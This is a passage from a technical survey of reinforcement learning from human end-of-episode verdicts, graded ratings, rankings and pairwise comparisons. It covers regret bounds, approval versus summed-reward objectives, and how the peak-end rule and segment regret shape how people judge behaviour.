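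An explorability assumption limits this excess. For every list v of length 1, some policy must make the average of v·φ(τ) at least ω, a fixed positive number. Features from different steps must also be orthogonal, for example because each step has its own entries in the list. The direct map meets the second requirement but not the first, because its entries are never negative. If every entry of v is negative, v·φ(τ) is negative under every policy. The assumption therefore needs features whose averages are positive under some policies and negative under others.

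Under these conditions, the learner first looks for the direction v it has explored least. It uses v·φ(τ) as an artificial reward, trains a policy on it with a standard algorithm and moves on to the next direction. No one has to judge these episodes, because the learner can compute the artificial reward itself. Afterwards, it still plays one of the resulting policies, chosen at random, with probability 1/t^(1/3) in episode t, which is 10% in episode 1,000 and 1% in episode 1 million.

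Over N episodes, this adds up to about 1.5·N^(2/3) episodes of exploration, and the regret bound grows at the same rate. The average loss per episode falls as 1/N^(1/3) instead of 1/√N, so halving it takes eight times as many episodes instead of four.

To plan, the algorithm keeps running totals of the score, the widths and the transition bonuses, rounds each total to a grid, and works backwards from the last step. Computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the grid is still very large. The transition bonuses alone can add up to 38 in a 20-step episode. For a planning error of 0.1, the proof then requires about 1.8 million grid points for each total, or 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations for every state, so anyone using the method would need a much coarser grid.

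In their experiment, Chatterji and colleagues use a simpler algorithm, the basic policy gradient method REINFORCE, which makes the actions in successful episodes more likely. An agent moves around a 10-by-15 grid for 30 steps and receives a 1 if it is at or next to a randomly placed goal during the last three. The agent learned to reach the goal, with results averaged over 40 runs. The experiment shows that one bit per episode can be enough on a small task, but it does not test either of the algorithms in the theorems, and it uses a fixed rule instead of a judge.

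### Grades without an order

Elahi and colleagues extend this approach to K grades, using the categorical model in which each grade has its own weights. They assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities. Their regret bound also grows like √N, but it contains a factor of exp(8B), compared with roughly exp(B/2) from the √κ in the binary bound. For B = 1, these factors are about 3,000 and 2.

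The theorem also requires a certain matrix to be invertible, but the matrix is never invertible as Elahi and colleagues define it. Adding the same list of numbers to the weights of every grade leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no amount of data can distinguish the original weights from the shifted ones. The usual remedy is to fix the weights of one grade at zero.

Their form of optimism is also unusual. The algorithm adds the same bonus to every trajectory's predicted grade and caps the result at the top grade, so the bonus affects the choice of policy only through the cap. The experiments use a bonus of 10/√n after n episodes, which is 1 after 100 episodes. If grades run from 0 to 3, every trajectory with a predicted grade of 2 or more then gets the same score of 3. Unlike the algorithm of Chatterji and colleagues, this one doesn't favour unfamiliar trajectories.

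The test environment is an 8-by-8 grid in which an agent has 50 steps to collect three coins, avoid a danger cell and reach a goal. Elahi and colleagues describe each trajectory with seven hand-built features, including the final distance to the goal and whether the agent picked up each coin. They ran 6,000 episodes with four and with six grades, and the agent learned the task in both cases.

### Rating-based reinforcement learning

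White and colleagues took a different approach to grades in 2024. Their method, rating-based reinforcement learning, replaces the hand-built features with a neural network and gives the grades an order. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works. The network assigns a reward to each step of a segment and adds them up. The algorithm then rescales the totals so that the lowest in a batch is 0 and the highest is 1. Grade i covers the interval from bᵢ to bᵢ₊₁, and the algorithm sets these boundaries so that each interval contains as many segments as the person gave that grade. For a segment with rescaled total x,

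P(grade i) is proportional to exp(−c(x − bᵢ)(x − bᵢ₊₁))

where c is a "confidence index". When we multiply out the brackets, every grade has the same term −cx², which cancels. With two grades and a boundary at b, what remains is

P(good) = σ(c(x − b))

This is the logistic verdict again, with a threshold. With more grades, two neighbouring grades are equally likely exactly at the boundary between them.

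In this model, a smaller c means a noisier rater. With c = 1 and a boundary at 0.5, even the best segment in the batch has only a 62% chance of being rated "good". With c = 30, a segment just 0.1 above the boundary has a 95% chance. Rose and colleagues recommend values near 1, but the effect of c varied between tasks. In tests with six grades and five values of c from 0.1 to 10, the average reward of a simulated two-legged walker stayed between 912 and 931, while that of a four-legged robot ranged from 228 to 478. A program gave all the ratings in these tests.

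Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, object that this way of training treats the grades as unrelated categories, although a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 1. The objection applies to the categorical model of Elahi and colleagues, but not really to this one, because the boundaries already put the grades in order. With six grades, from 0 to 5, equal intervals and c = 30, the model gives a 3 a probability of 23% if the predicted total lies in the middle of the interval for grade 4, but only 2% if it lies in the middle of the interval for grade 1. A prediction that is further off therefore incurs a larger penalty.

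Wu and colleagues combine the original loss with a second one that treats the grade as a number to predict, and let training set the balance between them. In simulations of six tasks with two to six grades, the combination generally did better than the original method. The improvement may come from the additional training signal rather than from the order of the grades.

### R4: learning from the order alone

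Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, do without boundaries altogether. Their method is called R4, short for Ranked Return Regression for RL. At each training step it picks one trajectory from every grade, ranks them by predicted return and compares the ranks with the grades. Suppose that three trajectories have grades 1, 2 and 0, but that their predicted returns put them in positions 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the average squared difference:

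[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²]/3 = 2/3

Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so a small change in the network usually has no effect on them. R4 therefore uses a smooth approximation of the ranks, which allows gradient-based training.

The older loss pulls the predicted returns of all trajectories with the same grade towards a single value, whereas R4 lets them differ as long as higher-graded trajectories have higher returns. Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function minimises R4's loss if and only if it ranks every higher-graded trajectory above every lower-graded one. The proof assumes that the rater makes no errors and that the network can represent the rater's true reward. If the rater makes random errors, R4 can still recover the right order provided that better trajectories receive higher grades on average.

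The order of the trajectories alone does not always determine the best policy. Suppose one policy always produces a middling trajectory, while another produces a bad one half the time and an excellent one the other half. If bad, middling and excellent trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 3, the second policy is better on average, by 1.5 to 1. If the returns are 0, 2 and 3, the first is better, by 2 to 1.5. Both sets of returns have zero loss under R4, so the choice of policy depends on which set training finds.

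#### Experiments with simulated ratings

Kharyal and colleagues first compared R4 with the older rating method on fixed sets of rated trajectories from three simulated robot tasks, with five runs per method. R4 had the higher average final return on all three. On Reacher, where an arm must reach a target and stay there, R4 averaged −19.9 and the older method averaged −39.1. On the other two tasks, the difference in final return could have been due to chance, but R4 learned significantly faster.

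In a second set of experiments, ratings arrived during training, and R4 was compared with four methods, three of which learn from pairwise preferences. R4 had a significantly higher final return than all four on four of six tasks. The clearest case was a simulated humanoid learning to stand, where R4 averaged 537 and no other method exceeded 31. On a walking task, R4 averaged 737 and the best competitor 627, with a reported p-value of 0.005. Five independent runs with this much variation would give a p-value of about 0.4, so the test presumably treated several episodes from each run as separate observations. R4 learned significantly faster than all four competitors only on the humanoid task according to the published figures, but on three tasks according to the paper's text.

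The simulated rater also made unusually fine distinctions. On the walking task it used 16 grades at first, most of them for poor performances, and later merged these into 10. A grade on such a fine scale can carry much more information than a preference, but a person might not be able to apply the scale consistently.

#### The user study

Kharyal and colleagues used ratings from eight people. Seven rated clips of Reacher, and six rated clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. The study used 100 ratings from each person for each task and trained a separate reward model for each person.

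| | R4 | Older rating method | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, average final return | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopper, average final return | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

Participants could choose how many grades to use, and they used from 4 to 12, with an average between 6 and 7 on both tasks. Some gave one of their grades to only a single clip. They also often gave different grades to clips with nearly the same return under the environment's reward function. Despite this variation, R4 worked almost as well with human ratings as with simulated ones.

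The instructions defined good behaviour for the participants. For example, staying near the target was better than reaching it several times, which was better than reaching it once and leaving. Without such guidance, their judgments might have differed more. Participants could also skip clips they were unsure about.

Participants rated their workload 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, so they did not find rating the clips hard. Nobody in this study compared pairs of clips, so we can't tell from it which kind of feedback is easier to give. Kharyal and colleagues cite White and colleagues as finding that ratings took people less effort than preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues take the opposite view in their survey.

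### When the features leave something out

The theorem of Chatterji and colleagues assumes that the learner knows φ and that φ is sufficient, meaning that two trajectories with the same features have the same chance of being judged "good", even if they differ in other ways.

Suppose again that z is 3 for a flat shirt and 1 for a creased one, but that the judge subtracts 4 if the robot dropped the shirt, which φ doesn't record. The robot drops half the shirts, flat and creased ones equally often. Flat shirts now pass 61% of the time, the average of 95% and 27%, and creased shirts pass 39% of the time, the average of 73% and 5%. Logistic regression fits these rates with z = 0.45 and z = −0.45, so a crease appears to lower z by 0.9 instead of 2. In a linear model, an independent missing feature like this would only add noise, but in a logistic model it also makes the other features look less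 important than they are.

The learner still favours folding shirts flat, but it cannot learn to avoid dropping them. A policy that folded every shirt flat and never dropped one would pass 95% of the time, compared with the learner's 61%, so the learner keeps losing about 34 approvals per 100 episodes. Its regret grows in proportion to N, and the √N bound no longer holds. Its confidence widths still shrink, because they depend on how often it has seen each combination of features and not on how well the model fits.

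A missing feature can also distort the weights of related ones. Suppose the model has no feature for dropped shirts, and the robot drops them only when it moves fast. The model then attributes the bad verdicts to the time taken, and its weights wrongly imply that the judge prefers slow folding. This does no harm as long as fast folding and drops occur together. If an engineer later fits a better gripper, fast folding becomes safe, but the robot is unlikely to try it again because the learned weights still favour slow folding.

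Comparing predicted and actual approval rates can reveal some of these errors. If the model predicts 95% approval for a group of trajectories and the judge approves 61% of them, the model is missing something. But when the robot drops half the shirts at random, the predicted rates are correct on average, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

Elahi and colleagues tested their method's robustness by replacing some labels with random grades, which slowed learning. This doesn't test for missing features, because uniformly random grades move every trajectory's expected grade toward the middle of the scale by the same proportion and so leave the best policy unchanged. Their simulated labels also came from the same seven features the learner used, so φ was sufficient by design.

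A richer feature map reduces the risk but makes learning slower. If the state shows when a shirt is on the floor, the direct map has entries for this at every step. Their effects still add up, so two drops would count twice as much as one, even if the judge cares only about whether the shirt fell at all. A map with a separate entry for every trajectory would be sufficient for any judge but useless for learning. Kausik and colleagues consider a judge who approves only one sequence of H actions, like the combination of a lock. They prove that any learner with only end labels then has regret of at least order √(A^H·N), the same exponential rate as for a learner that sees totals but not trajectories.

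Even with a neural network, R4's guarantee still assumes that the rater's reward is among the functions the network can represent. A network that takes only the current state and action as input, for example, can represent only Markovian rewards. The participants who gave different grades to clips with similar returns may have been inconsistent, or they may have responded to something that the environment's reward leaves out. Asking each person to rate some of the clips twice would help distinguish these explanations.

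## What the learner should maximise: approval, hidden reward or winning comparisons

Chatterji and colleagues want the policy with the highest average chance of a "good" label:

maximise E[σ(w·φ(τ))]

Here E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. Du and colleagues also assume that a logistic curve generates the verdicts, but they use the verdicts only to estimate the step rewards. Their learner then maximises the average return:

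maximise E[w·φ(τ)]

A trajectory with a higher return has a higher chance of approval, so the two goals rank single trajectories in the same order. They can rank policies differently, because a policy produces a mixture of trajectories and the chance of approval is not a linear function of return.

### A gamble that separates the two goals

Suppose a robot starts an episode in one of two states, with equal chance. Its first step is worth +2 in one state and −2 in the other, whatever it does. Both states then lead to the same third state, where the robot can choose a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of +2 and −2. The table gives the chance of approval for each choice.

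| First step | Safe action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | σ(2) = 0.881 | ½σ(4) + ½σ(0) = 0.741 |
| −2 | σ(−2) = 0.119 | ½σ(0) + ½σ(−4) = 0.259 |

To maximise approval, the robot should play safe after a good start and gamble after a bad one. Its approval rate is then 0.881 after a good start and 0.259 after a bad one, an average of 0.570. A memoryless policy can't do this, because the robot is in the same state in both cases. Always playing safe, always gambling and any random mixture of the two all average 0.500. A learner restricted to memoryless policies therefore gets 7 fewer approvals per 100 episodes, however long it trains. Under the summed-reward goal, all these policies tie with an average return of 0.

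After a good start, winning the gamble raises the chance of approval by 10 percentage points and losing lowers it by 38. After a bad start, winning raises it by 38 points and losing lowers it by 10. A robot that maximises approval is therefore cautious when it is ahead and reckless when it is behind.

The robot should even accept a lower average reward to play safe after a good start or gamble after a bad one. After a good start, the gamble is as good as a guaranteed total of 1.05, so the robot should prefer any safe action worth more than −0.95, even though the gamble is worth 0 on average. After a bad start, it should gamble even if the safe action is worth +0.9. Whenever the robot gives up average reward in this way, maximising summed reward would require the opposite action.

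The advantage of remembering the first step depends on the size of the rewards. If all the rewards in the example are ten times smaller, it falls from 0.07 to about 0.0002, because the logistic curve is almost straight near 0. Memory also matters mainly when an episode can still end on either side of the middle of the curve. If every total is very negative, σ(z) is close to exp(z), which is the product of exp(past rewards) and exp(future rewards). The past then multiplies the value of every option by the same factor, so the robot should seek risk whatever has happened so far. If every total is very high, the same argument applies to the chance of rejection, and the robot should always avoid risk.

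### Policies with a memory

Even without a logistic curve, the best policy may need memory if a feature depends on the order of events. Kausik and colleagues prove this with an example equivalent to the following. A lamp is green at the first step and randomly green or red at each later step, whatever the agent does. An episode succeeds if the agent presses one button until the first red light and the other from then on. An agent that remembers whether it has seen red always succeeds.

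At the third step, a memoryless agent that sees a green lamp can't tell whether the lamp was red at the second step, so either button is wrong half the time. The lamp is green at this step in half of all episodes, so the agent fails in at least a quarter of them, however long it trains. Its regret after N episodes is therefore at least N/4. The summed-reward goal would not help, since the only feature here is whether the whole sequence was right. Memoryless policies are enough for Du and colleagues because their goal is linear and their features are sums over steps.

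Planning over all histories takes a lot of computation. With only two states, two actions and ten steps, there are about a million possible histories. A policy must choose an action for each one, so there are roughly 2 to the power of a million policies. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which studies a different planning problem, notes that even writing down such a policy may be infeasible, so it looks for algorithms that compute a near-optimal action only for the current history.

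Learning is less of a problem than planning, because the next state still depends only on the current state and action. Kausik and colleagues use this structure to keep the number of episodes polynomial in S, A and H. A learner that treated each history as a separate state would have a regret bound that grows exponentially with the horizon. However, the structure doesn't make the optimistic policy any easier to compute.

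Often a short summary of the history is enough. In the gamble, the robot needs only its current state and its running total. If step rewards are whole numbers from −2 to 2, the total can take at most 81 values in a 20-step episode. With 10 states, a planner then has to consider at most 810 combinations of state and total at each step, instead of about 10³⁴ trajectories.

*Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds a similar structure for another nonlinear goal, the best return in k attempts. Memoryless policies are again insufficient, but the agent needs only the current state, the reward so far in this attempt and the best return from earlier attempts. A near-optimal policy takes polynomial time to compute, but finding the exact optimum is computationally hard. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), which treats attitudes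 to risk explicitly, also allows for memory by defining its policies over whole histories.

Du and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the learner's goal. Their algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling, so planning is fast, and with known transitions its regret grows like √N. They correctly criticise the algorithms of Chatterji and colleagues as either too slow to compute or having regret that grows faster than √N, but those algorithms solve a different problem.

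### Is the randomness part of the goal?

The choice of goal depends on why the same trajectory sometimes gets a "good" and sometimes a "bad". Suppose a laundry sends folded shirts to customers, some of whom are stricter than others. A shirt with z = 2 satisfies 88% of them. Each rejected shirt costs the laundry a refund, and an excellent shirt earns no more than an acceptable one, so the approval goal fits. It then makes sense to take a risk with a shirt that most customers would otherwise reject.

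Now suppose that a single inspector checks the shirts and that the verdicts vary only because the inspector's attention does. The laundry cares about the quality of the folding, which the verdicts measure only crudely. A robot that took risks because of the shape of the inspector's error curve would be responding to the inspector's mistakes rather than the quality of the folding, so the summed-reward goal fits better. Neither goal corrects a systematic error, so if the inspector always overlooks creases on the back, both lead to shirts with creased backs.

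Anyone can check how well a policy meets the approval goal by running it many times and counting the approvals. The average return is harder to check because it depends on the assumed curve. Suppose that three kinds of shirt pass 50%, 90% and 99% of the time. On the logistic curve, their values are 0, 2.2 and 4.6. A policy that produces the worst and best kinds equally often averages 2.3, so it beats one that always produces the middle kind. If the inspector's errors follow a normal distribution instead, the values are 0, 1.28 and 2.33, and the mixture averages 1.16, which is less than the middle kind's 1.28. The pass rates fit both curves equally well. Under the approval goal, the middle kind is better on either curve because it passes 90% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the mixture.

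Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove a similar result for comparisons. If the curve is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to identify, even with only two candidate curves. The same can happen if the judge never makes a mistake, because the comparisons then reveal only the order of the returns, as with R4. The learner can estimate how much better one trajectory is than another only if the judgments contain some noise.

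The flat upper end of the curve is also a bigger problem when the goal is to maximise summed reward. A learner that stops at z = 4 when z = 6 is possible loses hardly any approvals, but it loses 2 points of return in every episode.

### Winning comparisons

When people compare two trajectories, the learner could also aim to win as many comparisons as possible. This too can conflict with maximising the average return, as Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, even if the Bradley-Terry model describes the judge perfectly. Suppose that one policy always has a return of 1, while another has a return of 0 in 80% of episodes and 6 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average, 1.2, but it wins only

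0.8·σ(−1) + 0.2·σ(5) = 41%

of comparisons with the first. Its rare excellent trajectories can win only one comparison each, however good they are.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, treat winning comparisons and maximising hidden reward as two cases of one objective. The objective is the average of h(p), where p is the chance that a trajectory beats a rival and h is an increasing function. It equals the win rate when h(p) = p, and the average difference in return when h(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), because this function inverts the logistic curve. The same construction covers verdicts if p is instead the chance of a "good" label, in which case the first choice of h gives the approval goal and the second gives the summed reward.

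Zhang and Ranganath also prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model, all members of the family have the same optimum. Their result concerns generative models, which can choose their outputs freely and so can always produce the best one. A robot can't choose its trajectory freely, because cloth slips. It has to choose between mixtures of outcomes, and h affects that choice.

If preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, there may be no hidden reward to maximise. Munos and colleagues describe three equally common types of judge. Each type has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. The first prefers *b* to *a*, the second *a* to *c* and the third *c* to *b*. Across the population, each of these preferences holds by two to one, so every option loses to another. A reward model has to give all three options the same score. If the first type becomes slightly rarer, *a* gets the highest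 score, and a policy that maximises the score always chooses *a*.

Munos and colleagues instead look for the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against any rival. When the population has equal numbers of each type, this policy plays a, b and c equally often and wins half its comparisons against any rival. A small change in the population shifts these proportions only slightly. Wang and colleagues pursue the same goal for trajectories. If the judge looks only at the final state, they can find such a policy by letting two learners play against each other, each using an algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary chooses.

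### Regret for a pair of policies

If a hidden reward does exist, a learner can use comparisons to find the policy with the highest average return. It plays two policies in each round, πₜ and πₜ′, and a person says which of the two trajectories is better. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, measure the loss by the average shortfall of the pair, a quantity that Kausik and colleagues call dueling regret:

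dueling regret = Σₜ {V(π⋆) − ½[V(πₜ) + V(πₜ′)]}

Here V is the average return. The regret stops growing only when both policies are optimal, which makes sense if the people comparing the trajectories are users affected by both policies.

Pacchiano and colleagues also consider a regret based on how often the best policy would beat the two that the learner plays. They define the chance that one policy beats another as σ(V(π) − V(π′)), where V is a policy's average return. For bounded returns, they show that this regret equals the first kind up to a constant factor. The example in which the better policy won 41% of comparisons doesn't contradict this result, because under their definition that policy wins 55%.

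Since algorithms for single labels already exist, it is tempting to treat the pair as one large policy and the result of the comparison as its label. Kausik and colleagues prove that this fails whenever the policies differ in value. The label is then highest when the first policy is as good as possible and the second as bad as possible. Take three policies with values of 3, 2 and −1:

| Pair | Difference that the label reflects | Dueling regret per round |
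|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 and −1 | 4 | 2 |

An algorithm that maximises the difference settles on the last pair, which has the highest regret of the three, and a better algorithm for single labels only reaches this pair sooner. After 1,000 rounds at this pair, the dueling regret is 2,000.

### Playing only policies that may be the best

Kausik and colleagues repair the method with a rule that generalises one from Pacchiano and colleagues. The learner keeps a set of all the models of the rewards and transitions that are plausible given the data so far. In each round, it

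1. keeps only the policies that are optimal under at least one plausible model;
2. plays the two remaining policies on whose difference in value the plausible models disagree most.

Suppose that policy A is between 1 worse and 2 better than B, and between 1 and 6 better than C. C can't be the best policy, so the learner compares A with B, even though the difference between A and C is the most uncertain. Once the data show that A is better than B, only A remains, and the learner plays A against itself with no further regret.

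The proof uses the fact that the true model is very likely to be among the plausible ones, so the best policy π⋆ remains a candidate. If another policy π is also a candidate, it scores at least as high as π⋆ under some plausible model. Under the true model it scores lower, by its actual shortfall. The difference in score between π and π⋆ therefore varies across the plausible models by at least this shortfall. The learner plays the pair of candidates whose difference varies most, so neither policy's shortfall can exceed that variation. So a round with large regret also gives an informative comparison, and there can't be many such rounds.

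The resulting dueling regret grows like √N, with factors similar to those for single labels. Predicting differences between trajectories instead of single labels raises the relevant measure of the reward model's complexity at most ninefold. For a logistic model with d features and known transitions, the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues has a regret of order d√N, times a factor that depends on how flat the logistic curve is. Their features don't have to be sums over time steps, so both parts of the rule search through policies with memory. The guarantees limit the number of comparisons but not the computing time.

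To convert comparisons into rewards, Wang and colleagues instead record one trajectory at the start and ask people to compare later ones with it. If a trajectory wins 88% of these comparisons, its return is about 2 higher than that of the recorded one. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then use this difference as its reward. The learner asks for new comparisons only if the plausible reward functions differ on a trajectory's return, so the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of episodes the algorithm needs.

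Comparing each trajectory with the same recorded one is equivalent to giving a verdict with a different threshold, so it has the same weakness at the flat ends of the curve. If the recorded trajectory is poor, good and excellent trajectories both beat it almost every time, so the comparisons barely distinguish them. The recorded trajectory may also be much worse than anything the learner now produces, which is a drawback when the judges are users, because they have to see it.

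## How people judge a sequence of behaviour

The sum model implies that adding a bad moment to an episode can only make the episode worse. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) calls this principle temporal monotonicity and shows experimentally that people often violate it.

### The peak-end rule

In one experiment, 32 male students put one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. They put the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds and kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The students reported their discomfort on a dial from 0 to 14. It averaged about 8.4 at the 60-second mark of both trials and fell by 2.65 points during the extra 30 seconds. When the students had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the longer one, even though it added 30 seconds of discomfort. Of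 the 21 students whose discomfort had fallen by at least 2 points, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a replication without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

Kahneman and colleagues explain this with what psychologists now call the peak-end rule. People judge a past episode roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its last one:

overall judgement ≈ ½ × (peak + end)

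The two trials had similar peak discomfort, but the longer one ended more mildly. Its length hardly affected the students' ratings of overall discomfort. Most knew which trial had lasted longer, but their estimates of duration had a correlation of only 0.08 with those ratings.

A person who rates a robot is observing its performance, so studies of observers are more relevant here. In an earlier experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people saw a series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, which another person had supposedly given at five-minute intervals. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. The longer series has a higher total (19 against 15), but the average of its peak and final ratings is lower (6 against 8). Across all the series, peak and end explained 94% of the variance in people's judgements, and duration explained only another 3%. Doctors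 and nurses who estimated patients' overall discomfort during a colonoscopy also relied mainly on the worst and final moments. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but their length was unrelated to these estimates.

The same pattern appears in judgements of whole lives. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, people rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above one with some mildly pleasant years added at the end.

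### What the rule predicts for a video of a robot

Suppose a rater watches a robot fold a shirt in four steps, with mistakes ranging in severity from 0 (no mistake) to 10. The severities are 0, 2, 5, 8 in one episode and 2, 5, 8, 4 in another. A rater who follows the peak-end rule averages the worst and final severities and gives scores of −8 and −6, so the second episode looks better although it contains more mistakes. A learner that assumes each score is the sum of the step rewards must attribute the difference to the one step the episodes don't share. It therefore estimates that a mistake of severity 4 is worth 2 points more than a flawless step.

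Under this rule, some mistakes also have no effect on the score. If the worst mistake has a severity of 8, smaller ones lower the score only if they come last. After dropping the shirt, the robot therefore has little reason to avoid creasing it.

A reward function that depends on the step number could capture the extra weight people give to the last step, but not the weight they give to the worst step, because which step is worst depends on the rest of the episode. A planner could still account for this by tracking the worst mistake so far.

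### How far the rule holds

In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end value and people's overall evaluations. The average over the whole experience predicted evaluations about as well. The effect of duration was close to zero.

The average is the sum divided by the number of steps, so if all episodes have the same length, a judge who averages ranks them exactly as a judge who adds does. Neglecting duration is then harmless, and the meta-analysis gives no clear reason to prefer the peak-end rule to the sum model. People found the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. Its average is slightly lower, at 4.75 compared with 5, but such a small difference hardly explains their judgement.

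The peak-end rule does worse for varied experiences. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (*From Experience to Memory*, 2019) showed 40 students a 14-minute virtual reality film with both cheerful and violent scenes. The students retold the film and rated how they had felt during each part. The average of these ratings explained 46% of the variance in their overall evaluations a week later, compared with 29% for the mean of the most positive part and the last part. Immediately after the film, the most positive part was the best single predictor, explaining 42% of the variance. The ending alone was not a significant predictor at either time. One weakness is that the students rated the parts from memory, just after giving an overall rating that may have influenced them.

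Other studies have found similar results. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research on ordinary days in three national samples, where the time-weighted average of people's feelings best predicted how they rated the day, and how the day ended hardly mattered. Mah and Bernstein found little evidence for the peak-end rule in three experiments with small gifts such as toys and candy. The strongest demonstrations of the rule involve pain or other intense feelings, which people are unlikely to have while watching a video of a robot folding laundry.

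### Partial return and segment regret

Direct evidence comes from people comparing short clips of an artificial agent's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues (2017) used the usual model, in which people prefer the clip with the higher total of step rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call this total the partial return and propose that people respond instead to the segment regret.

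Let V*(s) be the highest average return that any policy can achieve from state s onwards, and let Q*(s, a) be the highest it can achieve after first taking action a. For a segment c,

partial return(c) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)

regret(c) = Σₜ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

Each term of the regret is the amount of future return that an action gave away. It is 0 for an optimal action and positive for any other. The partial-return model is the Bradley-Terry formula with partial returns in place of returns. The regret model has the same form, but regret counts against a segment:

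P(c₁ preferred to c₂) = σ(regret(c₂) − regret(c₁))

If the transitions are deterministic, most of the terms in the regret cancel, which leaves

regret(c) = V*(first state) − [partial return(c) + V*(last state)]

The regret model therefore takes into account where a clip starts and what situation it leaves the agent in.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −1. The first clip then has a partial return of 0 and the second has −1, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first. But the first driver has gone from safety to a certain crash, which gives a regret of 100, while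 the second has done as well as anyone could, which gives a regret of 0. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer the second clip, as most probably would.

When transitions are random, segment regret also doesn't depend on luck. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, and its regret is the same whether or not the ticket wins, but its partial return is high if the ticket wins.

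#### The experiment with a delivery van

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and both end the episode. Each move subtracts 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, coins add a point, and roadblocks subtract one. The instructions presented these points as dollars. After some practice, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Knox and colleagues excluded people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

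Knox and colleagues scored each model by the average of −log(probability that the model gave to the person's answer), so lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69. The partial-return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57 on preferences they hadn't been fitted to. These scores mean the models typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 54% and 57%, so the regret model is better, but neither predicts individual answers well. One reason is that people could also answer "same", and any model scores at least 0.69 on those answers. In a separate test that used only pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's situation more.

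They then used each model to learn a reward function and computed the best policy for it. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model was almost always slightly ahead. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial-return model's results, and without that batch it did worse than random driving.

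The regret model may have an advantage beyond describing human judgement more accurately. In 100 simulated grid worlds, Knox and colleagues generated preferences with each model and then learned from them using the same model, so its assumptions about the preferences were correct. The regret model still reached near-optimal performance more often at every dataset size, because preferences based on regret contain more information about which actions are best. However, learning from them takes more computation, since V* and Q* change whenever the estimated rewards do.

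#### What unlimited preferences could reveal

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if infinitely many preferences, covering all pairs of segments of a given length, always lead to a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable, with or without noise. A segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal. Such segments rank above all others, so the preferences reveal the optimal actions in every state.

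The partial-return model can fail this test. If people never make errors, their preferences reveal only the order of the partial returns. As with R4, that order may not determine whether a gamble is worth taking.

Noise does not help if episodes can have different lengths, because adding a constant to every step reward leaves all comparisons between equally long clips unchanged but can reverse the goal. For example, a van that loses a point per step should reach its destination quickly, but adding 2 points to every step reward would make it best never to arrive. A fixed horizon removes this problem. Comparing complete episodes of different lengths can also solve it, because a constant of 1 raises the return of a 20-step episode by 20 points and that of a 10-step episode by only 10.

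The last failure concerns clips of a single step, which contain no information about how heavily the person discounts future rewards.

### Where the two models agree

Clips usually end before the outcome is settled, whereas complete trajectories do not. Suppose that two trajectories start in the same state and end in terminal states, where no further reward is possible, and that the transitions are deterministic. Then V*(last state) is 0 for both, and V*(first state) is the same for both. The regrets differ by as much as the returns, so the regret and partial return models give identical probabilities. Knox and colleagues mention this special case only briefly, but it is central for end labels. Under these conditions, their evidence against partial return does not count against using the return to model judgements of whole episodes.

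A rater who judges a single trajectory by its regret would give it a value of R(τ) − V*(first state), which is the return minus a constant. In a regression on scores from episodes of equal length, the fitted step rewards absorb this constant. In a logistic model of verdicts, the constant shifts the threshold. If the best possible return for a shirt is 4, a perfectly folded shirt has z = 0, and the model predicts that it passes only half the time. A realistic model therefore needs an adjustable threshold.

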